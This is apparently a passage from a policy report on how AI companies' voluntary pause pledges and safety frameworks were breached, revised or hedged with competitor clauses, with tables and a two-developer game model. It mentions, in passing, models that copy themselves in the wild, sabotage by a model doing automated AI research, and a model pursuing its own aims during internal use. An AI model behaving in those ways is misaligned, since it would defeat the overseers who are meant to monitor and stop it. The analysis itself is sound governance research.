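The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, under the label "experimental". Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card. Google did not make clear to the magazine whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined this one, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release. A longer report at the end of April mentioned outside testers without naming them.

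On August 29, 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed it, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. One of them, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of a dangerous race if companies like Google treated the commitments as optional. The lawmakers asked Google to set a timeline for publishing safety reports on future models.

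Google denied the charge. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute rigorously checked its models. But Google also said it gave the institute this model only after releasing it.

Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on the paragraph. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* relies mainly on two. In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess risks before deployment, and PauseAI argues that publishing a report weeks late violates the spirit of this promise. "Spirit" is a sensible word here, because a company can finish its assessment before deployment and publish it afterwards. Labelling the release "experimental" does not help Google much, because the commitments make no exception for experimental releases, although they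 do not define deployment either.

PauseAI has a stronger case under paragraph VIII, where the companies promise to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved, "if at all". Google could have met this promise with one sentence stating that the British institute had not seen the model before release. Journalists asked in April, and the answer came out in August. Google can still reply that the paragraph has no deadline and that it has now explained. Google also had no clear duty to give the institute early access. The text encourages companies to share details with their home government, meaning that of the country where they are headquartered, which for Google is the United States.

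Google seems to have defeated the purpose of paragraph VIII for about five months without clearly breaking its wording. Nobody had the authority to settle the parliamentarians' complaint, so the dispute ended with a letter and a conflicting press statement. If Google had promised to publish the safety report on the day of release, anyone could have checked whether it kept the promise by comparing two dates.

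The delay also matters for the promise to stop, because if a company publishes its test results weeks after releasing a model, no one can use them to object to the release before it happens.

### Later summits and newer pledges

Britain named the first summit in the series, held in 2023, the AI Safety Summit, while France named its own the AI Action Summit. The companies' frameworks were due by the French summit, but a nonprofit, rather than the summit, publicly graded what they had delivered. India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Neither the French nor the Indian summit led Mistral or Z.ai to publish a framework.

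Since September 2026, many of the Seoul signatories have signed new texts. After a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its four points focus on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The new pledge is still voluntary, but it may improve on the Seoul text because audits could provide the outside checks that text lacks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step toward an industry standard but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

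In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes ten principles for a human-centered approach to developing AI. That aim is much broader than a threshold for stopping, so it is harder to say what would violate it.

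The Paris Call for AI Safety, which President Macron launched in November, deals more directly with stopping. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks effective enforcement. A shutdown mechanism also only lets a company turn off a model it has already built, whereas at Seoul the companies agreed not to build one they could not make safe. Five months before Mistral made the Paris promise, the Future of Life Institute found that the company had not yet published the framework it owed under the Seoul commitments.

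## How do revision clauses weaken a pledge before it is tested?

A company can amend a pause pledge long before a model reaches the threshold, when few people are paying attention. The loss from amending, *r* in the earlier inequality, is large if a board repeals the pledge on the day an alarming test result arrives. It is much smaller if the board removes one requirement at a time and calls each change a clarification. Anthropic amended its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rewritten theirs too.

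### Who can change a framework

Anthropic's basic rule since 2023 has been that the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. Under the July 2026 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes. The officer also makes judgment calls about what the policy means, and so can both interpret a requirement and propose amending it. Anthropic must publish the new text and list the differences by the day it takes effect, so it can announce and apply a change on the same day.

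Anthropic's board has to consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before amending the pledge, but it does not need the trust's consent. The trust can veto Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, the company's periodic assessments of its own models. The board could remove that veto by amendment, even if the trustees objected. The trustees could respond by electing different directors, but only after the change.

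OpenAI gives its board a weaker role than Anthropic does, since Anthropic's board must approve any change. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee decides on changes, and the board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review such decisions. It became an independent oversight committee in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). OpenAI's 2023 framework also required staff who wanted a change to submit the evidence for and against it, but the 2025 version does not.

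OpenAI keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. OpenAI's legal staff run the update process and present material changes to the board's safety committee "for oversight". The company has up to 30 days after a change to publish its reasons.

Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and sends the new version to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name. The version history describes the changes made in April 2026 but gives only dates for the three earlier versions.

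| Framework | Who proposes or recommends changes | Who decides | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the trust | New text and changelog by the day the change takes effect |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse | None promised |
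| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group or any of several senior officers | Not stated; legal staff run the process | Reasons within 30 days after the change |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Not stated | Unnamed governance bodies review | None promised |

None of these companies needs an outsider's consent to loosen its framework, and none has to wait before a looser rule takes effect. Either requirement would make a framework harder to loosen. If an outside body had to agree, the company would have to persuade someone who gains nothing from its next product. A waiting period would keep the old rule in force when the company most wants to change it.

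An outsider whose approval is required might refuse to let a company fix a bad rule, and a waiting period could keep a useless test in place while staff waste time on it. If the waiting period applied only to loosening, a company could strengthen its safeguards immediately, but someone would have to decide which changes count as loosening, and Anthropic's record shows that this is not always obvious.

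### Anthropic's changes from version 1.0 to 2.2

Anthropic made its first large revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) attributed the revision to a year of implementation and learning. The main change was to how the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 1.0 relied on tests specified in advance, which staff could change only with the board's approval. Under version 2.0, staff had to make an affirmative case, meaning an argument from all the available evidence that the model was still far enough from the threshold.

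Anthropic explained in the changelog that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. On paper, the new rule was stricter in one way, because it partly reversed the burden of proof, as a critic of the 2023 policy had wanted. But it was harder to enforce, because Anthropic would judge its own argument and outsiders no longer had a fixed score to check.

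Anthropic also dropped its rule that early signs of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, would trigger ASL-3 safeguards. Suppose a model had passed 52 percent of the replication tasks before those safeguards were ready. Under version 1.0, that score would have crossed the 50 percent threshold and required Anthropic to pause training while it investigated. Under version 2.0, the same ability was only a "checkpoint" that required more testing and faster work on safeguards while training continued.

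This change clearly loosened the duty. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. That is plausible, since Anthropic had written in 2023 that an ASL-3 model would probably be unable to survive in the real world. But this means the company already held that view when it set the threshold, so it is hard to tell how much it had learned since.

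Other changes in October 2024 strengthened the pledge in some ways and weakened it in others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and it introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards, on which internal critics and outside experts would comment. However, it dropped the requirement that an ASL-3 model withstand expert attacks before its own staff could use it, and instead required only access controls and monitoring for internal use.

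With this version, Anthropic published a review of its compliance with the old one. The review listed four shortcomings, and the new policy relaxed the requirements behind two of them. One set of tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, which the new policy extended to six months. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer in the old policy, and the new policy required only informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities.

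The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic said the extra time had produced better tests. The buffer mattered more. Anthropic said nobody could yet predict one with confidence, which may be true, but it had promised one a year earlier. The company deserves credit for reporting these failures, which outsiders would have struggled to find. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its rules more flexible.

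Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, released in March 2025, dropped the promise to define each level's tests before training a model at the level below. The 2023 version had left ASL-4 undefined, and the promise committed Anthropic to filling that gap before it trained an ASL-3 model. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new version also added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and gave more detail on the safeguards that advanced research abilities would require.

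Anthropic did some of the work it had promised, but in version 2.1 of its policy it replaced a commitment to have tests ready with a commitment to reconsider. Less than two months later, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. On its web page of policy updates, Anthropic described version 2.1 as minor and clarifying, and mentioned the new commitment but not the dropped one, which appears only in the changelog attached to the policy.

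Anthropic made the change with the most suspicious timing on May 14, 2025, about a week before its ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights took effect. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

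Anthropic argued that neither group much affected the dangers the standard was meant to address. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried that many people would get access to an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to do so by bypassing the filters than by theft. For automated AI research, it worried about sabotage by the model itself. Anthropic added that few employees could steal a model.

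A single employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone an unguarded model, which weakens the first argument. Anthropic could reply that this is unlikely, but it cited no new evidence about insiders in the changelog. It called the revision minor, although the change loosened the standard. A skeptic would suspect that the company lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one in time. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because Anthropic didn't say whether it already met the old standard. If looser rules had required a 90-day wait, the change would have taken effect on August 12, and Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or delay.

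### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI replaced its whole framework at once. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer guidance on safeguards. It would now track a risk only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons, along with autonomous replication, to a list of topics for further research, and it removed persuasion from the framework.

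When OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a society-wide response. It would rely on its usage rules, including a ban on political campaigning with its products, and on investigations of misuse.

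In 2023, OpenAI illustrated its framework with the example of a newly trained model that reaches the high level for persuasion. OpenAI would withhold the model until safeguards reduced the risk to medium, and would tighten security against foreign disinformation groups. The 2025 framework would require neither step for the same finding. The strongest objection to this change is that successful persuasion may be hard to remedy, because the people it has convinced will not want a remedy. OpenAI later covered "harmful manipulation" in its legal framework, but said that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it.

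OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. This probably weakened the pledge very little, since neither level had stopped a release. The changes to the critical level matter more, because that level can halt development. The new version reserves it for new kinds of threat, such as a model that helps an expert design a highly dangerous new pathogen. The old framework rated a model critical if it could help anyone make a known one. The new version would rate that model only high, so OpenAI would need safeguards before releasing it but could keep developing it.

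OpenAI's new framework no longer has a critical level for models that can survive and copy themselves in the wild. For cyberattacks, however, OpenAI made the critical level easier to reach. A model used to have to find serious flaws across all software projects without human help, but now it only has to do so in many well-defended critical systems.

The main addition was the Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and what risk remains. It replaced a method from the old framework that OpenAI now called flawed, in which staff tested a model for dangerous abilities, added safeguards and ran the same tests again. A model might refuse every question in such a test and still answer them for a user who knew how to get around its refusals.

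*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, agreed that the old method was inadequate and found the new structure more sensible. It also welcomed the attention to risks from a model that pursues its own aims while OpenAI uses it internally. But it objected that OpenAI had not said how certain it must be that its safeguards work. The company only has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own managers decide what is sufficient. The post concluded that the new framework was not much of a commitment. That seems right about the standard for safeguards, although OpenAI's reports should at least make its reasoning easier to examine.

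OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside audits. In 2023 it said that independent third parties "will" audit its test results. In 2025 it promised outside testing only if it thought a release warranted it and if such testing was available and feasible. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the new wording is weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

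OpenAI did not mention this change in the framework's change log. It also did not mention that it had ended its commitment to test models whenever effective compute more than doubled, or that it had removed "unknown unknowns", a category for dangers nobody had yet identified.

### Telling learning from retreat

The companies defend revisions by arguing that a new kind of policy has to change as they learn more. In 2023, Anthropic compared writing its policy to "building the airplane while flying it". This defense clearly holds for some changes. OpenAI's old way of testing safeguards would have given false comfort, and its critics agreed that it had to be dropped. Anthropic could hardly have known in 2023 how long a good round of testing would take.

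But learning should sometimes show that a rule was too lax. If outsiders can predict that a company's next revision will loosen its duties, the pledge was never as strict as it looked. The exception is a rule that the company deliberately made too strict at first and can expect to relax later. Anthropic's replication threshold may have been one. Even so, much of what Anthropic added between 2023 and 2025 was paperwork or thresholds for more advanced models, while several of the duties it removed already applied or soon would have.

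The timing of a change, like its direction, is evidence of its motive. A company that loosens a rule a week before it matters may be avoiding a delay, while one that does so years earlier has little to gain yet. Timing is not proof, because companies also learn most about a rule when they are about to apply it. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. This gave it a good reason to improve its framework, but also meant that a strict framework would begin to cost the company money.

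How a company announces a change also matters. If it is confident in its reasons, it loses little by describing the change prominently and early. Finally, it matters who gains. A company that accepts a new burden has probably learned something, or at least changed its mind sincerely. In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised the security level it recommends for models with dangerous biological, cyber or manipulation abilities, partly to protect against insiders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judged the update an improvement overall. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders.

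| Change | When the old duty applied | Direction | How the company disclosed it | Who gained most directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval, October 2024 | Already; missed by three days | Looser | Openly, with the missed deadline | Anthropic, and perhaps the quality of its tests |
| Anthropic drops the promise to define the next tests, March 2025 | Within about two months | Looser | In the changelog but not on the updates page | Anthropic |
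| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Within about a week | Looser | In the changelog, as a minor revision | Anthropic |
| OpenAI introduces Safeguards Reports, April 2025 | Before any model reached the high level, by its own account | Better method, vaguer standard | Openly | Both OpenAI and outsiders |
| OpenAI makes outside audits optional, April 2025 | Already | Looser | Not in the change log | OpenAI |
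| Google DeepMind raises its recommended security, April 2026 | Unclear | Tighter | In the version history | The public |

By these tests, the longer testing interval and the Safeguards Reports look mostly like learning, and the optional audits look like retreat. The exclusion of insiders looks like retreat too, but it is unclear whether Anthropic already met the old standard in May 2025. If it did, it gained little by lowering the standard, and the change may not have been a retreat. Companies could settle such questions by stating, whenever they loosen a rule, whether they were complying with the old one and whether it would have delayed a model. Anthropic came close to doing this in October 2024, when it published its review of the first year.

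The most important rules may change again before they apply. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

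## What happens to a pledge when competitors do not match it?

A company can get out of a pause pledge without amending it if the text already provides a way. A competitor clause, which loosens or tightens a commitment according to what other developers do, can serve this purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made some allowance for their rivals' conduct. They give similar reasons: one company's safeguards reduce the danger less if others don't adopt them, and Anthropic thinks a company that stops alone may even do harm.

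### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues in its July 2026 policy that the world could become less safe if one developer stops training so that it can build safeguards while others keep releasing models with weak protections. This is because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, a company that lowers its own share of the risk can still increase the total risk from all developers, which is what matters. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

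The argument leads companies to look at marginal risk, the risk a company's model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Suppose one unguarded model on the market creates a 10 percent chance of a biological attack within a year, a second raises it to 11 percent, and a third to 12. A company whose two rivals have already released such models adds only one percentage point by releasing its own, so it can argue that holding back would cost it a fortune and protect almost nobody. But each rival can say the same about its own model, and together the three have created a 12 percent chance of an attack. Marginal risk is a misleading measure when companies are all watching each other, although it is sensible for a company that cannot influence the others.

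In 2023, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. It explained in a footnote that it left out other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic held that a catastrophic risk from those models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

The case for continuing assumes that rivals are close behind and less careful, and that a company loses its influence when it leaves the frontier.

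Whether a company can pause alone and keep its lead depends on how long it pauses and how close its rivals are. A company with a nine-month lead can stop for six months and still be ahead when it resumes, and almost any lead would survive a two-week pause. The argument that competitors will overtake a company that pauses is therefore much stronger against long pauses. Karnofsky thought that meeting the security standard Anthropic's old policy implied for its next thresholds might have meant pausing for years. The leader is also partly responsible for how close its rivals are, since competitors learn what is possible from each new model, and each one attracts money to the whole field.

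The evidence that rivals are less careful is mixed. The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic only slightly above OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down voluntarily. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

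A defender of the argument can fairly reply that one reckless developer near the frontier is enough to justify continuing, and xAI got an F from the same graders. But a company then has to show that a particular careless rival is close, which is harder than pointing to competition in general. Developers may also flatter themselves about their own caution, and if each one thinks it is the careful one, they can all use the argument to justify continuing.

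A company that pauses keeps some influence because it still has its staff and existing models. Anthropic planned in 2023 to keep serving customers during a pause, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved its research into more secure systems. Safety research can therefore continue for a while, but it would become less relevant as other companies' models improved, and falling revenue would eventually limit it.

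Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. However, they largely accept that the collective-action problem is real.

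Karnofsky doubts that a lone pause would work as a signal. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity. He also describes a wide gray zone in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. Anthropic was in that position with biological weapons when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and more than nine months of further work, including a randomized trial, had not settled the question. A company that stopped for years on such evidence might appear to be raising a false alarm. The objection seems weaker for a short pause after an incident that everyone can see.

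### How the exception widened

The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed for only one kind of competitor. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only if AI would be useful in stopping the catastrophe. It would act only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

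METR's proposal for such policies, also from 2023, set a looser condition for continuing development but called for more disclosure. A developer could continue if it judged the risk from others to be unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

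Anthropic moved toward this model when it broadened the exception in the second version of its policy. In the May 2025 text, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

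Suppose an ordinary, law-abiding competitor is two months from releasing a poorly filtered model that can help novices make biological weapons. Under the 2023 exception, Anthropic would have had to keep its own safeguards, because the competitor is careless rather than "clearly" bad and no global catastrophe is imminent. Under the 2025 wording, it could have begun lowering them before the competitor's release, and it no longer had to consult a government first. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote to the paragraph on how it changes its policy, which may help explain why so many readers thought the pledge was unconditional.

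In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its own requirements in an area of risk if another developer develops or releases a system with high or critical capability in that area and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and provide information to show that they are.

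Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. They also quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw this as a warning of a race to the bottom. OpenAI's clause is stricter than their report suggests, and stricter than Anthropic's, because the rival must already have acted and OpenAI must keep stronger safeguards than the rival. But the rival's safeguards could be very weak. If OpenAI's filters normally block 95 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's block 20 percent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 30 percent and still be more protective. The main restraint would then be OpenAI's own judgment that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

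OpenAI may not need the adjustment clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. At this stage OpenAI does not have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's or announce an adjustment, though it does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue more broadly that the framework guarantees no mitigation practices. If they are right, the clause matters less than the looseness of the framework's ordinary requirements.

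Google DeepMind also takes rivals into account, though not through a separate exception. In February 2025, it called security a "collective-action problem" because one company's measures benefit society much less if others do not take them (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework it published that month warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This was the broadest competitor clause, since it covered the whole document and set no conditions.

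The warning no longer appears in that passage of the April 2026 version. Instead, Google DeepMind considers rivals in its routine decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few protections are publicly available. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if others apply the same level to similar models. For models that can automate AI research, it does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors it considers before deployment, but it may still accept weaker security on the same grounds.

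| Text | Conduct by a rival that counts | Conditions on loosening | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 (2023) | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | AI helps in the defense; public explanation where possible | Consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 (2025) | A developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic admits the overall risk and argues for regulation | None before the change |
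| OpenAI, marginal-risk clause (2025) | A developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, public notice, safeguards above the rival's | They receive information to check the comparison |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 (2026) | Similar models are available with few protections | Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk acceptable | None required |

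Anthropic does not appear to have used its exception. Its list of policy updates up to May 2026 includes no such case, and it says that a situation close to the one the exception covered has not yet arisen. In February 2026 it removed the pledge itself, partly on the reasoning behind the exception, and replaced the footnote with a short list of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

It is harder to be sure about the other two companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and in May it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Its August announcement concerned a model that might have reached the critical level, a case in which a company might cite its rivals as a reason to adjust. The announcement described stronger safeguards and did not mention an adjustment. Google DeepMind could let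 a rival's weak protections sway a decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

### A game with two developers

Two developers must each decide whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If both continue, each gets 1. The payoffs include everything the developers care about, including safety as they see it.

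Without a pledge, each company does better by continuing development. If its rival pauses, it gets a payoff of 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If its rival continues, it gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose both companies publish a pledge to pause, and breaking it lowers a company's payoff by 3. The table shows one company's payoff from pausing, followed by its payoffs from continuing under four arrangements.

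| | Pause | Continue, no pledge | Continue, unconditional pledge | Continue, pledge with competitor clause | Continue, pledge amendable for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival pauses | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Rival continues | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |

An unconditional pledge makes pausing the better choice in both rows, so the pledge holds whatever the rival does. If both companies have pledged, both pause and get 3. If only one has, it pauses and gets 0 while its rival continues and gets 5. Anthropic warns about this second outcome, and a board that expects it will be reluctant to sign such a pledge or will look for a way to amend it.

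The competitor clause waives the penalty of 3 when the rival continues. If the rival pauses, the company still pauses, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2. If the rival continues, the company continues too, because its payoff is 1 rather than 0. Both pausing and both continuing are now stable outcomes, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone.

Which of the two happens depends on what the companies expect of each other. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Pausing is better when

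3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 1/2.

So a company will pause if it thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to pause, but not if it thinks the chance is 40 percent. Having more competitors makes a pause less likely. Suppose there are three rivals, each 80 percent likely to pause independently of the others, and any one of them can trigger the clause by continuing. The chance that all three pause is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, which is barely enough. With a fourth such rival, the chance falls to 41 percent, and the company would continue even though it thinks each rival is 80 percent likely to pause.

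If a company loses only 0.5 by amending its pledge, it continues whatever its rival does, because it gets 4.5 rather than 3 if the rival pauses and 0.5 rather than 0 if the rival continues. Both companies then end up with 0.5, slightly less than if they had made no pledge. In the earlier inequality, the gain from continuing, *g*, is 2 when the rival pauses and 1 when it doesn't, and both are larger than the 0.5 lost by amending. A competitor clause would not help, because a company whose rival had paused could ignore the clause and amend the pledge. Both companies could be relied on to pause together only if each would lose more than 2 by amending its pledge.

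The game's numbers are invented, and it has companies choose only once, whereas real companies choose repeatedly. Its payoffs also count only the companies' own gains and losses. The public might prefer one developer pausing to none, even if that developer fared badly as a result. The game cannot settle whether the public should prefer this, which is what the argument about lone pauses is about.

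### Who can see the rival, and who decides

A competitor clause can support mutual restraint only if each company can tell whether the other has paused. Companies release models publicly but train them in private data centers, and most people learned of OpenAI's two-week pause because OpenAI announced it. If one company wrongly concludes that its rival has resumed training, it may resume its own. The rival can then invoke its own clause and resume as well, ending the pause for both.

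Such mistakes are more likely under a clause that applies when a rival is about to cross a threshold, like Anthropic's in 2025, than under one that requires the rival to have acted. OpenAI's clause is less prone to them when the rival has released its model, but it also covers systems a rival has developed and not released. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor commitments apply, and will have to use its best judgment.

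The mistake may also be a convenient one. Suppose the rival has paused, but the company continues and claims that the rival has not. If the claim succeeds, the company gets 5 and pays nothing. If outsiders see through it with probability *q*, the expected cost is 3*q*, so the company prefers to pause only when

5 − 3*q* < 3, that is, when *q* > 2/3.

Outsiders would therefore have to catch at least two of every three false claims. They are unlikely to do so when the evidence consists of a rival's secret training runs and the company's private opinion of that rival's safeguards.

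The companies have mostly kept this judgment for themselves. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer settled any unintended ambiguity, which could include what counted as an "equivalent" safeguard. OpenAI's leaders also have the final say. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes that company for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Williams and Freund point out that a company that keeps its pledge but plans to use the escape clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. The people under that pressure would also decide whether the argument was good enough.

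OpenAI's promise to share information is a partial remedy, because outsiders could check whether its safeguards were still better than the rival's. A rival that has paused could also help by proving it, and has good reason to, since a competitor that cannot see the pause may use the doubt as an excuse to continue. But none of these clauses requires a company to ask its rival for proof before loosening its own safeguards.

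## Why did Anthropic withdraw its pause pledge in February 2026, and did it break a promise?

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy on February 24, 2026, and the new version contains no general promise to pause. The company had apparently never used the old policy's exception for careless competitors. It expected its models to reach thresholds at which the old policy would have required a long halt, and it did not think halting alone would make the world safer. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but its employees had told outsiders for years that the policy bound the company, and some of those outsiders say it broke a promise.

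### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that language and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic promises to argue for these industry-wide recommendations, but does not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

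| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause | No general duty to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Written case that a model able to automate research is safe | Required | Recommended for the whole industry |
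| Competitors' conduct | An exception in a footnote | An appendix with three cases |
| Public assessment of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for better safeguards | Standards tied to thresholds | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic's firmest remaining promise is to keep its existing ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are, though it may change the details. These protections include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, point out that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. That is reassuring about the models of early 2026, but the pause pledge was meant for later, more dangerous models.

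The largest loss for those later models is in security. The research organization RAND defines a Security Level 4, which is meant to stop state-level adversaries from stealing model weights. If Anthropic built a model that could help a well-funded team design a pathogen far worse than COVID-19, the old policy would have required roughly that level of security or a pause. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Anthropic still thinks that developers of such a model would probably need Security Level 4, but it has not promised to reach that level itself.

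For a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic promises to complete ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development activities, and use AI to search those logs for signs of trouble. It recommends, but does not promise, that developers across the industry show that no user, thief or employee, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could finish all the work it promises and still be unable to show this.

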